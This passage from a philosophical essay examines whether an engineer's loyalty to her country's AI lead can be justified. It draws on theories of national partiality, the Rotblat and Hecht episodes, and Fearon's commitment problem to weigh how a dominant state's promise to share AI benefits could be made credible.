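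That condition is plausible for a marriage but harder to establish for a country. Railton thinks nearly everyone needs to feel part of something larger and more lasting than their own circle, and he gives ethnic and regional identities as examples. But people can meet that need in other ways. McMahan suggests that someone might be a pacifist, a philosopher, a southerner and a squash player all at once, and get a sense of belonging from each. He thinks people with several such loyalties would be less willing to die or to kill for any one group, though he leaves open whether most people could live this way. The engineer might do just as much good if she were devoted to her research team, her town or the cause of making AI safe.

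Critics also doubt that an attachment like Juan's is genuine. Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that relationships differ in the conditions that govern them as well as in people's day-to-day motives. Two colleagues might eat lunch together every day and enjoy it equally, even though one of them would stop coming if the other left the committee that decides on promotions. Even if he never thinks about the committee during lunch, most people would hesitate to call him a friend. Cocking and Oakley conclude that the consequentialist's problem is the disposition to end a relationship when it fails to serve the good, so the problem remains even when the consequentialist isn't thinking about the good.

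Railton replies to this kind of objection that "contingency is not expendability". Friendships end when people move away or change, and we don't conclude that they were never real. A critic would have to show that Juan's particular condition would destroy his marriage, and Linda might well value him more because he cares whether his life is morally defensible. But Railton adds that it probably matters what a commitment is contingent on, as well as how contingent it is.

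Whether the engineer is loyal to the United States depends on the condition she attaches to her support. She might say that she will stand by the country unless it does something seriously wrong. Many of her compatriots could accept this, and moderate patriots say much the same. Or she might say that she will stand by it only while its lead is better for the world than any other country's would be. That would not be loyalty, because she could withdraw her support when the United States had done nothing wrong and Canada had merely become slightly better.

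The convergence argument gives her the second condition, since it depends on comparing countries. Railton's examples fit the first better. He even lists a patriot's commitment to country, and a parent's to a child, among those that are "remarkably non-contingent".

Juan loved Linda because of who she was and what they had been through together, not because he had worked out that the world is better when people have close marriages. That thought reassured him that he could go on loving her. The engineer may love her country for similar reasons, such as the people she grew up with or the schools that taught her. If so, the benefits of an American lead might help justify acting on that love, but they are not why she has it. If she has no such reasons, Railton's account has no attachment to justify, and she is in the same position as the Dutch specialist who hopes the Americans will win.

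## National loyalty with grounds of its own, limited by what outsiders are owed

The engineer has been trying to justify her loyalty by its benefit to the world. She could instead say that she sides with the United States because it is her country, and treat the effects on other people as a limit on what she may do for it. Many defenders of national partiality argue this way. They must explain why sharing a country matters, but they don't have to show that one country's lead is best for everyone.

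### Ground and limit

A Canadian programmer might choose to work on a government project to build AI for Canada's hospitals because the project is Canada's. She doesn't believe a Canadian lead would be best for the world, and she admits she could do slightly more good in California. But before accepting the job, she checks that the project isn't stealing foreign companies' models or endangering people in other countries.

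She favours the project because it belongs to her country. Her choice is permissible only if the project doesn't wrong outsiders, but that isn't her reason for choosing it. Many projects in Denmark and Japan don't wrong anyone either, and she has no wish to join them.

Suppose her work would produce 70 units of benefit for the world if she stayed in Canada and 75 if she moved to California. The convergence argument can't justify her staying. On her own view she may stay, because nobody has a right to the extra five units. She is exercising what Lange (2022) describes as permissible partiality, the permission not to do what would be impartially optimal.

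So she needs to show only that the project is "not unjustly harmful to others", a much weaker claim than "best for everyone". Some people may be worse off because of it. If Canadian hospitals stop buying a Danish company's software, the company will lose business, but it had no right to keep its customers.

Setting limits on national loyalty doesn't give a reason for it. In *Cosmopolitan Patriotism as a Civic Ideal*, Erez and Laborde discuss Stephen Nathanson and Kok-Chor Tan, who hold that patriotism is permissible as long as it respects impartial moral constraints. Erez and Laborde point out that supporting a local football team usually respects those constraints too, and that this doesn't explain why anyone supports the team. They also contrast a French patriot with a foreigner who loves France. Both may care deeply about French politics, but the foreigner doesn't see herself as one of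 the French people, so she need not feel responsible for what France does.

### A shared history of doing good

In *The justification of national partiality*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka asks whether favouring one's nation is more like favouring one's family, which most people accept, or one's race, which most people condemn. According to Davis (2021), in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, Hurka thinks people may be partial to those with whom they share a history of doing good or suffering evil. Their reasons for partiality are stronger if they have interacted more and produced more good.

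On Hurka's account, compatriots can have a real reason to favour one another because of the good they have produced together, though a much narrower reason than sisters have. Most Canadians have never met, so in terms of interaction their relation is far weaker than that of two sisters who grew up together. But they have jointly paid for a health service that has treated millions of people, which is more good than most families ever produce.

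This fits loyalty much better than the convergence argument does, because a shared past doesn't transfer to another country. If Denmark builds a better health service next year, the Canadian programmer still won't have built it with the Danes. The researcher in Shenzhen has his own history with other Chinese people, so he can have the same kind of reason to favour China, and the programmer doesn't have to say he is on the wrong side.

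The history has to be a good one, however, and an American who relies on Hurka must count slavery as well as the campaigns against polio. Even a good history gives her a reason to care about Americans, which is not by itself a reason to support an AI race. If racing makes a catastrophe more likely, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, someone who is partial to Americans has a particularly strong reason to oppose it.

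### Nations as communities

The political theorist David Miller bases national loyalty more on what a nation is than on what its members have achieved. In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, Miller (2005) holds that a group creates special duties if it is valuable in itself, is not inherently unjust, and couldn't be the kind of group it is without those duties. Friendship meets these conditions, since people who felt no special duty to each other would hardly be friends. Miller thinks nations meet them too, and adds that national identity helps sustain democracy and social justice. For instance, a taxpayer in Vancouver may be more willing to support a stranger in Halifax if she thinks of the stranger as a fellow Canadian.

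In his talk *And Who is My Neighbour?*, Miller borrows a definition from the French historian Ernest Renan, who said in 1882 that a nation consists of a shared legacy of memories and a present desire to live together. The resulting duties can be extensive and require great sacrifices if the nation's existence is in danger, especially in war. In normal times they are mostly those of a good citizen, such as paying taxes, voting, and opposing the government when it harms fellow citizens.

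Taking a job at an American AI laboratory isn't among those ordinary duties. To show that she owes her country more, the engineer would have to argue that the contest over AI already resembles a war. People who speak of a race for survival may believe this, but they need separate evidence that the rival is that dangerous.

### How much can nationality support?

McMahan doubts that compatriots owe one another anything just because they are alike. He describes experiments in which researchers told people that they belonged to a group who overestimated the number of dots on a screen. They then favoured other members of the group, even if what they had been told was false. So the warmth people feel towards compatriots doesn't show that nationality matters morally.

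Sharing something worthwhile doesn't create a duty either. McMahan imagines two philosophers who both value rational argument, and thinks they might be permitted to favour each other a little but have no duty to. A real duty would still bind a philosopher who converted to mysticism, so it can't depend on values that people may change.

He does accept two other sources of national duties. People who benefit from cooperating with others should do their fair share, and people owe gratitude to the nation that gave them their language, education and institutions. This gratitude is owed to the nation as a whole, so a citizen helps individual compatriots partly to help the nation flourish. The engineer may well owe the United States something for her schooling. But she could repay it by teaching or by trying to correct the country's faults, and she doesn't have to help it win a contest.

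A more thorough sceptic would give nationality no independent weight. Miklós (2009, *Nationalist Criticisms of Cosmopolitan Justice*) starts from the view that only individual people matter ultimately, and that they matter equally and to everyone. He accepts that political communities may produce goods that are valuable in themselves, but says nationalists must still explain how these goods could override the claims of outsiders. For example, a festival may mean a great deal to a village, but that doesn't give the villagers a right to their neighbours' water.

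The Canadian programmer has a partial answer, because she acts on her loyalty only when choosing among things she may do anyway, so it doesn't override anyone's claims. But how much she can favor Canada depends on what outsiders can claim. If they were entitled to an equal share of everything Canada produces, she would have almost nothing left to favor it with.

### Harming outsiders and failing to help them

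Miller limits national partiality by distinguishing between harming people and failing to help them. He allows a country to give its own citizens extra weight when it decides whom to help, but not when doing so would violate other people's basic rights. In a passage that Davis quotes, Miller says it would be wrong to divert a runaway trolley from a compatriot onto a track where it would hit a foreigner. He thinks morality requires "strict impartiality at least as far as nationality is concerned" in this case.

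By this standard, the American government could let American hospitals use a new security model first, but it couldn't break into a German hospital's computers to protect one in Ohio.

The harms Miller lists in his talk go beyond killing and injuring people to include taking their natural resources, forcing them into one-sided trade, and imposing political authority on them without their consent. He thinks the world would be very different if governments took this list seriously.

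He also recognises some duties to help. A country should keep its promises, repair the damage it has done and protect foreigners who have served it, such as the interpreters who worked for British troops in Afghanistan. It should also share what it can give away with almost no loss to itself. Miller thinks a country that withheld scientific or technical advances out of spite, or to preserve its relative advantage, would be acting illiberally. This is awkward for supporters of an AI lead, since a lead is a relative advantage. They can reply that a country would lose a lot by sharing a model that helps attackers, but that reply doesn't apply to a model that only reads X-rays.

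McMahan likewise thinks a parent who can't save everyone may save her own child rather than two strangers, but may not kill an innocent child to obtain organs for her own two children. Because nationality is a weaker relation than parenthood, he expects the restrictions on favouring compatriots to be stricter.

### The navy and the fishing boat

Davis adds that partiality among compatriots covers only some goods and some settings. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sarah Stroud, in which the cellist in a quintet can't afford a new bow. Because the quintet needs the bow, another member might buy it for her with money that could have gone to famine relief. That member would have no similar reason to pay her other bills.

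Nationality covers much more than music, including health, safety and education, but whether it gives people a special reason to help each other still depends on the setting. Davis imagines a plane crash on a remote island, with survivors from many countries and too few supplies. Two of the survivors happen to be compatriots, but he thinks neither has a special reason to help the other, because their nationality has nothing to do with why they are there.

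Then a small ship from their country's navy arrives, with room for only some of the survivors. Davis thinks the crew have a reason to take their compatriots first. If a fishing boat had come instead, its crew should have rescued whoever needed help most, even if they were all of the same nationality. Unlike the fishing boat, the navy is an institution that compatriots share and pay for, partly so that it will protect them.

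A private AI laboratory with customers worldwide looks more like the fishing boat. The engineer might object that the laboratory depends on American schools and roads. Davis considers the same objection about the fishermen and finds the connection too weak, because counting it would bring in almost everything that compatriots do. If he is right, she may have no reason to be partial to Americans in most of her work. She would have a reason if she joined a public programme to protect American hospitals from cyberattacks, and the Canadian programmer already has one.

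Outsiders can change the setting too. If terrorists attack a beach resort because all its guests come from one country, Davis thinks the guests gain a reason to look after one another first. Likewise, if the Chinese government sabotaged laboratories because they were American, their staff would have a reason to protect one another that competition for customers doesn't give them.

Davis's main example is war. Hurka argued that a father may throw a grenade to save his daughter from an attacker even if it would also kill several bystanders, as long as he isn't aiming at them. He thought a nation at war may likewise give its own civilians' lives some extra weight. David Lefkowitz replied that nobody may kill even one foreign bystander in this way to save someone who is only a compatriot. Davis grants this for the sake of argument, but says it doesn't settle what nations may do in war, because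 war threatens the institutions and self-government that compatriots share. He leaves open how much extra weight compatriots' lives should get.

### Scarce medicines and scarce chips

When the early Covid-19 vaccines went mostly to rich countries, Beaton, Gadomski and colleagues (2021) asked in *Crisis Nationalism* whether governments could put their own citizens first. They found that the main defences of national partiality all assume some duties to outsiders. One defence is that citizens owe one another more because they cooperate under shared institutions. But this cooperation doesn't cancel what they owe outsiders, just as two people who start a business together still have to repay their debts to others.

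They conclude that partiality is morally questionable if it:

- denies other countries an equivalent opportunity to obtain goods that preserve life;
- makes existing global injustice worse; or
- is possible only because of an existing unfair advantage.

Miller discussed a very similar case in 2007, a flu pandemic in which a government has only enough vaccine for some of the people at risk. He thought the government could justifiably treat vulnerable compatriots before more vulnerable foreigners. Beaton and colleagues reply that we need to know how the government got the vaccine. If it could outbid poorer countries only because of past injustice, it had no clear right to spend its wealth that way.

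They also distinguish depriving people of something from failing to help them get it. They think the American government blocked other countries' access to the antiviral drug remdesivir when it bought three months' supply. By the same distinction, an American company that doesn't sell its model in Kenya is failing to help Kenyans, but American officials who stopped a willing supplier from selling chips to a Kenyan hospital would be depriving them. The officials might still have a good reason, such as keeping the chips from a hostile army, but then that danger would be their justification, and partiality to Americans would add nothing to it.

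Applied strictly, these conditions might never allow rich countries to favour their own citizens, because the world has never been fair. Beaton and colleagues leave governments some discretion, provided that governments sincerely consider outsiders' claims before deciding and do something to offset the harm to them. A country that keeps vaccine for itself could suspend patents so that others can make their own. A country that keeps its best security model at home for a few months could pay to repair the software that hospitals in poorer countries use.

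### Could seeking dominance be permissible?

A country could keep a modest AI lead within all these limits, but it is much harder to see how it could seek a decisive strategic advantage without breaking them.

Miller's list of harms already includes imposing political authority without consent. Erez and Laborde draw on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, so that a slave is unfree even under a kind master. By this standard, a dominant United States would make other countries unfree even if it left them alone, as its supporters might answer that it could. The patriot whom Erez and Laborde describe is committed to her own country's freedom and to non-domination as a basic value, so she could hardly want other countries to live at her government's mercy.

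Davis thinks compatriots share certain goods in wartime, including self-government and safety from aggressors. Americans can have both without being able to rule Brazil.

Giving Americans extra weight doesn't help much either. Suppose, contrary to Miller's view, that a country could weigh its own citizens' freedom more heavily than other people's. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so if each American's freedom counted ten times as much as a foreigner's, the American total would be 40, compared with 96 for everyone else. The two sides would balance only if each American's freedom counted 24 times as much. Even this assumes that American freedom is at stake. If the alternative is a world that nobody dominates, the other 96% would lose their independence to give Americans something they don't need in order to be free.

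Countries also cannot all be dominant at once. McMahan suggests that nations should follow the example of families. Clans and dynasties once fought over territory and power. Families in most Western countries no longer do, yet their members are still intensely loyal to one another.

### Defence against a rival who wants the same

The strongest argument for seeking dominance assumes that someone will dominate anyway. Imagine that the Chinese government is months away from a decisive advantage and intends to use it. Treaties have failed, and sabotage would cause a delay of only a few weeks. The United States can prevent this only by gaining a decisive advantage first.

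In this situation, however, Brazilians will be at some government's mercy whatever the Americans do, so an American victory doesn't deprive them of independence they would otherwise have kept. Americans will keep theirs only if they win, which puts them in a position like that of someone trapped in a building with an attacker, who may surely grab the only gun. Davis thinks national partiality applies in this kind of situation, and Miller thinks duties to the nation become most demanding in it. Even Cécile Fabre, who rejects giving compatriots' lives extra weight in war, allows citizens to defend rights they hold jointly.

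This argument holds if its assumptions are true, but they are very strong. Preventing China from dominating the United States is usually a much smaller task than being able to dominate everyone. The United States might only need to keep up with China, protect its networks and remain able to retaliate, none of which requires power over Brazil.

An American who argues this way also needs good evidence of what China intends. A Chinese official could make the same argument, citing the White House's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. If fear of the other side's ambitions were enough, each government could race for dominance in self-defence, and by doing so give the other an excuse to race too. So a government should use this argument only if it has seriously tried to reach an agreement and has strong evidence that its rival is seeking dominance anyway.

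Even then, self-defence justifies force only while the threat lasts. The person who grabbed the gun may hold off the attacker, but may not keep everyone else in the building at gunpoint afterwards. A victorious United States would likewise have to give up its power over countries that had never threatened it, perhaps by putting its most powerful systems under shared control. The risk that China could try again could justify inspecting Chinese data centres for years, but not keeping the power to overrule Brazil.

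## What becomes of the loyalty when the benefits fail to appear

Suppose the United States gains its lead, and by 2035 most people in Malawi are no better off as a result. The engineer joined the American effort because she expected it to benefit everyone. What she should do now depends on what went wrong and whether she can still do anything about it.

### Four kinds of failure

American AI may never produce the benefits. The new drugs may fail in trials, and the laboratories may make most of their money from advertising. If so, the engineer was wrong about step 2, and both she and the Dutch specialist have lost their reason for helping. If she replies that the lead at least stopped the Chinese government from dominating everyone, she is claiming a different benefit from the one she was counting on, and she would need evidence that China would otherwise have dominated everyone.

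Or the benefits may exist but stay in the United States. If Americans live longer and Malawians don't, the engineer's colleagues may not notice that anything has failed, even though her moral case for the lead has become a self-interested one.

The lead may also do more harm than good. Malawi might get cheap medicines from a government that dictates its trade policy, or the race might end in a war over Taiwan. This is more serious for the engineer, because she may be helping to wrong people. If the benefits had merely failed to appear, she could have kept her job, as she could keep any harmless job, but if the lead does harm, she has to give up at least the part of her work that contributes to it.

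Finally, the benefits may just be late. A treatment that saves 500,000 lives a year is still well worth having if it reaches poor countries four years after rich ones, though two million people it could have saved will have died in the meantime.

A late benefit is hard to tell from one that a country is keeping for itself. Suppose the engineer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, and that a late benefit has a 30% chance of arriving in any given year. If the benefit is late, there is about a 34% chance that it still won't have arrived after three years. If the country is keeping it, it certainly won't have arrived. So after three years without the benefit, the chance that it is late has fallen from 50% to about 26%. She can reasonably be patient for a while, but she should become less patient with each year that passes without results.

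### Leaving, staying and finding another reason

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when his reason for joining it disappeared. He had joined to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In March 1944, Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*, the project's director, General Leslie Groves, remarked over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

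Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany, but they stayed. Most often, they said they wanted to see whether the theory worked before debating how anyone should use the bomb. Some feared for their careers. Others had found a new justification, that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly.

A new justification may be a good one, but it may also support a different action. Rotblat had wanted a bomb to deter Germany from using one, while his colleagues' new reason supported dropping it on Japan. The engineer might likewise join to cure diseases and later say that the American lead protects American jobs. She should ask whether she would have taken the job for that reason alone.

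Unlike Rotblat, a Pole who had come with the British team, the engineer would be leaving her own country's project, and she may want to stay and change it. Carl Schurz, a German revolutionary who became an American general and senator, gave the best-known statement of this response. The quotation archive WIST (2012) dates it to a Senate speech of February 29, 1872, in which he accepted the slogan "My country, right or wrong" and added, "if right, to be kept right; and if wrong, to be set right."

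Schurz thought his country's wrongdoing gave him more to do for it. When the United States defeated Spain in 1898, he wrote often to President McKinley urging him to refuse colonies, according to the encyclopedia profile *Carl Schurz*. In his 1899 Chicago address, *The policy of imperialism*, he called "Our country, right or wrong" a deceptive cry when people used it to hide selfish schemes. But the United States had already agreed to buy the Philippines from Spain for $20 million, and the islands did not become independent until 1946.

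Reform can be slow, and the engineer has to decide what to do in the meantime. She can stay in the country, vote and write to her senators even if she stops training models. If she stays in her job, she should be able to say what she is changing there that she couldn't change from outside.

Her original argument implies that she should instead help Canada, or a project shared with China, if either would now do more good, as far as the law and her promises of secrecy allow. Schurz would hardly have thought that he could set his own country right by moving to one that behaved better.

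She could also stay loyal until the failure is gross, as Goodin's bystanders do before they replace a lifeguard. This has some merit, because people who abandon a project at every setback never finish one, and a government can correct its course after a bad year. But waiting is safe only if she will still have some influence when the failure becomes obvious.

### Keller on bad faith

The engineer may also fail to notice. Simon Keller thinks patriots are especially likely to miss their country's failures, and Keller (2005), in *Patriotism as bad faith*, made this the basis of a case against patriotism itself. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

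1. A patriot is loyal to her country because it is hers, not because of its merits.
2. But she must also believe that her country has real merits. Someone who thinks a country is rotten to the core may still love it, but would be using words strangely if he called himself its patriot.
3. Evidence against those merits therefore threatens her loyalty, so she has a motive to explain it away.
4. She can't admit to that motive and go on believing that she has judged the country fairly. She has to hide it from herself.

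Keller calls this bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for hiding an unwelcome truth from oneself. In *Against patriotism*, he describes a milder form of it in how he watches his football team, Geelong. Whenever a close decision goes to the other side, he decides that the umpire is wrong, though the umpire is much nearer to the play. This matters little in football, but patriots can apply the same habit to a massacre. In Sardoč and Keller's interview *The trouble with patriotism* (2023), Keller says he suspects that patriotic love prepares people to minimise their country's crimes.

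The philosopher Eamonn Callan disagrees with Keller, but one of his examples closely fits the engineer. In *Patriotism Without Bad Faith* (2011), Callan imagines a man who loves his father simply because he is his father, but wrongly believes that this love is justified only if his father is better than other men. Every report of his father's faults threatens that love, so he plays the faults down. If he dropped the belief, he could admit them and still love his father.

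The engineer is in the same position if she loves the United States because it is hers but thinks only the benefit to the world justifies her loyalty. She has to keep believing that an American lead is best, which is a more flattering belief than that America is decent. It is also easier to protect from evidence because much of it concerns the future. If no benefits have reached Malawi yet, she can say they are late. The Canadian programmer who works for Canada because it is hers has less to defend. She can admit that Denmark's health service is better without putting her loyalty in doubt, though she too may be slow to notice if her project wrongs someone.

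### What Hecht saw

The American poet Anthony Hecht served as an infantryman in the Second World War. He told an interviewer late in his life that one morning five or six German women came over a hill towards his company, leading small children and waving white flags. Two of the company's machine guns opened fire and killed them all. For the rest of the day the soldiers made excuses, saying the women might have been carrying bombs, or radios to direct artillery. Hecht wrote that the morning left him "without the least vestige of patriotism or national pride".

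Callan tells the story to show that patriotism and honesty can be hard to reconcile. Costa (2011), in *The Fragility of Patriotism*, thinks it is also a counterexample to Keller. Hecht believed in his country, met strong evidence against that belief, and gave up both the belief and the patriotism instead of deceiving himself.

Keller could reply that Hecht was never much of a patriot. Costa answers that Hecht had been willing to die for his country and felt the loss deeply. Keller could also say that Hecht did tend to deceive himself, but the massacre overwhelmed that tendency. But if someone who changes his mind on good evidence still counts as secretly biased, no evidence could show that a patriot was honest.

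Costa also thinks Keller sets the standard for honesty too high. Everyone interprets new evidence partly in the light of what they already believe. A physicist who gets one odd reading, for example, checks the instrument before giving up the theory. This becomes bad faith only when people use it to dismiss compelling evidence and would keep the belief almost whatever happened.

She is right that Hecht shows bad faith isn't inevitable. But while Hecht lost his patriotism that day, others who had seen the same killings talked themselves out of what they had seen, much as Keller would predict. Hecht also changed his mind only after seeing a massacre, and the engineer is unlikely to see anything like that. If the benefits of AI fail to reach Malawi, she may learn of it from a table in a report, and it will be easy for her to find a reason to think next year will be different.

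Callan also tries to avoid bad faith by basing patriotism on hope. Zarah Ghahramani, a student whom the Iranian government imprisoned and tortured, consoled herself with the thought that she would still have Iran, by which she meant its people and poets, not its rulers. Callan argues that she needed only a reasonable hope that Iranians could build just institutions, not a belief that Iran had a fine record. The hope was reasonable because Iranians are as capable of building such institutions as anyone.

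Costa is less sure. Unjust governments often have many supporters among the people, so a reformer may have to change the people too. In bad enough circumstances, hope becomes another way of refusing to face facts. The engineer may reasonably hope that the United States will one day share its AI fairly, and work for that, but her hope is not evidence for the claim she needs, that an American lead is best for the world now.

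Costa concludes that an honest patriotism must be fragile, because a patriot with a sense of justice may always learn something that forces her to give it up.

### Loyalty with conditions

Fragile loyalty sounds like a contradiction, because people usually value loyalty for holding when things go badly. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of attachments helps explain how far they must hold. In *Restating the claims*, a reply to critics of his book *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), he distinguishes a good such as friendship from the "thin benefit" that comes with it, such as a favour. A fair-weather friend does favours too, but a real friend would also do them if circumstances were different, including in ways that will almost certainly never happen. Pettit calls such goods robustly demanding.

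He requires friends to help only when the reasons for helping still hold, nothing weightier overrides them, and the friend is able to act. Someone who misses a friend's birthday to take an injured stranger to hospital is no worse a friend for it.

Pettit writes about relations between people, but his test works for countries too. It explains why the engineer can be loyal and still leave if the United States seriously wrongs other people. Like Railton's Juan, she would give up her attachment only for a weighty moral reason. She would stay even if a rival offered her twice the salary or American laboratories fell behind.

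She fails the test if she would leave as soon as a Canadian lead would be slightly better for the world than her own country's. She might say that the extra good is itself a weightier reason. But if any slight advantage elsewhere counts as weightier, her country can't rely on her, just as no one could rely on a friend who withdrew a favour whenever someone else deserved it slightly more.

The four failures therefore affect a loyal person differently. A country that tried to produce benefits for everyone and failed has done nothing to forfeit her loyalty, and may need her more. If the benefits are late, she has reason to be patient, within limits. If her government is keeping them, much depends on whether outsiders had a right to them. If her country is seriously harming other people, that can override her loyalty altogether. An engineer who relies only on the convergence argument must reconsider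 her position in all four cases.

Pettit adds that a disposition can protect someone now without lasting forever. Hecht could have been truly loyal the day before the massacre and still have been honest the day after it.

### When the threat to withdraw stops working

Suppose the engineer has set her conditions and thousands of others have set similar ones. Suppose too that foreign governments and suppliers have said they will also stop cooperating if the United States keeps the benefits for itself. Their threat matters only while the United States needs their cooperation.

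In a simple model, a state shares only if it would lose less by sharing than from the penalty its supporters can impose for not sharing. Suppose it would lose 5 a year by sharing. Before the state is dominant, its supporters can impose a penalty of 8, because it needs their skills, chips and business. Once it is dominant, its AI systems do the research and run the factories, so the penalty falls to 0 and the state won't share.

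| | Before dominance | After dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sharing, per year | 5 | 5 |
| Penalty for not sharing, per year | 8 | 0 |
| Does the state share? | Yes | No |
| Benefit due to outsiders, per year | 2 | 20 |

If dominance comes after three years, outsiders receive 2 a year until then, or 6 in total. They were due another 140 over the next seven years and get none of it. The state therefore delivers about 4% of what it promised, even though it kept its promise for the first three years.

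When the state became dominant, the engineer would have seen nothing wrong. It had always shared the benefits, and none of her conditions for leaving had been met. By the time they are met, nobody will need her work, so her leaving will have little effect.

The model leaves out goodwill. A government that cares about people abroad might value their gains at, say, 6 a year, and would then share even without a penalty. Supporters of an American lead are in effect relying on this. But generous and selfish governments behave alike while the penalty is 8, so years of sharing before dominance are weak evidence of which kind a government is. Voters could also replace a generous government with a selfish one at the next election.

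Pettit explains why outsiders might want more than a high probability of generosity. People are content to make a benefit more probable when it depends on nature, as they do when they get vaccinated. But they have reason to want it secure when it depends on another person's will, so they welcome the law's protection even among neighbours who wish them well. Malawians who depend on the continued goodwill of a dominant state have no such protection.

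### Fearon's commitment problem

Political scientists call this difficulty a commitment problem. War is costly, so there should nearly always be an agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting. James Fearon asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing can't commit to not using that power later.

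His model has a rising state, A, and a declining one, B. Suppose they dispute something worth 1 a year forever, each values next year's gains at nine-tenths of this year's, and war would reduce B's payoff by 1. The whole prize is then worth 10. A's chance of winning a war is 40% now and will be 80% from next year.

If B fights now, it has a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 10 and loses 1 in the fighting, for an expected value of 5. If it keeps the peace, the most A can offer is to let it have everything this year. From next year, A will demand 90%, the most it can demand without B fighting. B attacks because peace would give it only 1 this year and 0.1 a year afterwards, worth 1.9 altogether.

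Both states would prefer to divide the prize permanently, with 45% for A and 55% for B. A would get 4.5, compared with at most 4 from war now, and B would get 5.5. But B knows that next year A would be strong enough to demand more.

Neither state has misjudged the other in this model, and neither has a hidden wish for conquest. Fearon stresses that B fights because it fears the *peace* it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. Germany's leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing strength partly for this reason. Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. (Fearon doubts that such fears caused the war by themselves.)

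The American promise to share AI has the same weakness. The engineer and her country's foreign partners can't start a war, but like B they have to act before they lose their leverage. If they expect the sharing to stop, the best time to withdraw is while the state is still sharing. It is odd to expect this of loyal supporters, and their withdrawal could destroy the project even if the state would have kept its promise.

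The Chinese government can start a war, and it too has a reason to act early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and argues that commitment problems in particular contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Powell (2006) shows that the same basic mechanism operates when states bargain over something that will affect their future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. Advanced chips are similar today, because a country that gives them up may have less bargaining power later.

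### Britain and the bomb

Britain learned how unreliable such a promise can be. In the secret Quebec Agreement of August 1943, it pooled its work on the atomic bomb with the Americans. According to a State Department record, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". According to the same record, the successful use of the bomb and Japan's surrender then caused a "new orientation" in atomic relations between the two countries.

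Meanwhile, Congress was considering Senator Brien McMahon's bill on atomic energy, which Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, notes at first provided for some international exchange of scientific information. By the time President Truman signed it in August 1946, it restricted the sharing of both civilian and military data. Britain, which had helped the Americans when they needed it, lost its access within a year of the bomb's success.

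The United States also had other reasons for secrecy, including fear of spies, so the case doesn't show that it stopped sharing merely because it could. But later events suggest that leverage mattered. Britain built its own atomic bomb by 1952 and tested a thermonuclear design in November 1957. The following July, the United States signed a broad agreement to exchange nuclear technology with Britain. Britain received the benefit about twelve years late, when it had nuclear technology of its own to offer, and Malawi couldn't have obtained it that way.

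### Making the promise harder to break

The failure conditions that the engineer gave her colleague help guard against bad faith, but they help with timing only if they apply while leaving still has an effect. "No African hospital has the best security tools by 2028" might meet that test, but "The United States doesn't share its wealth once it is dominant" does not.

Her conditions are also effective only if others leave with her. If each departure imposes a penalty of 0.02 a year on the state, hers alone will change nothing, but 400 people leaving together would impose the full penalty of 8. They have to be able to tell one another why they are leaving. Security officers at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues didn't hear his argument. Before joining a secret AI project, engineers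 would need to secure the right to explain why they leave.

A state can also share in advance, in forms that it can't easily take back. An account on an American company's model is a poor choice, because access can be withdrawn quickly; the order of June 2026 cut off users abroad overnight. Published weights, trained engineers and data centres that other countries own are much better. Suppose the state could also build foreign data centres, at a total cost of 7 a year before dominance, that would later produce benefits of 8 a year on their own. It would agree to do so, because the penalty is still 8. Outsiders would then receive 62 over the ten years instead of 6, unless the dominant state seized the data centres by force.

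Fearon's theory suggests that this could serve the leading state too. A rising power may have an incentive to give away some of its new strength, because doing so may avoid an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some as well.

But giving power away can create the same problem in reverse. Finland refused to cede some small islands to Stalin in 1939, largely because it feared he would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. The United States might likewise fear that a country given a large stock of chips would use it to press for more. Fearon notes that this kind of deadlock arises only if the smallest possible transfer makes a big difference to the balance of power. Chips can be divided into small batches, so the United States could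 hand them over in instalments and stop if a recipient misused them. It couldn't do that with a single decisive breakthrough. Sharing early also narrows the lead, so anyone who values the lead because it gives time for safety work has to accept less time.

The remaining approach is to keep the penalty from falling to zero. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan still supplied machines and chips that a dominant United States couldn't replace, they might be able to impose a penalty of 6 a year, and the United States would still lose less by sharing. But if American factories learned to make some of these products and the penalty fell to 4, the sharing would stop. Advanced AI might speed up that learning, and a government that expected the dispute could stockpile chips first. The partners would therefore have to monitor their own leverage as closely as they monitored American conduct.

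They could also ask for a veto. Britain had one under the Quebec Agreement, which barred either country from using the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, but lost it when the agreement lapsed in January 1948. The arrangement with Britain and Canada that followed was weaker still. In notes for presenting it, the State Department described an informal and interim arrangement that didn't require the Senate's approval, and remarked that "this device seems to suit our book". That informality also made the arrangement easier to abandon. A public treaty would be harder to leave, and a veto would be stronger still if the partners physically controlled something the most powerful systems needed to run, such as data centres on their own soil. But Belfield warns that if every partner had such a veto, the project might never decide anything.

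Partners with leverage may also use it only for themselves. The Dutch government could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines until Dutch hospitals got the best models, then drop the threat. People in Malawi have no such machines to withhold. To protect them, the partners would have to commit in advance to using their leverage on others' behalf, and Malawians would have to trust that promise too.
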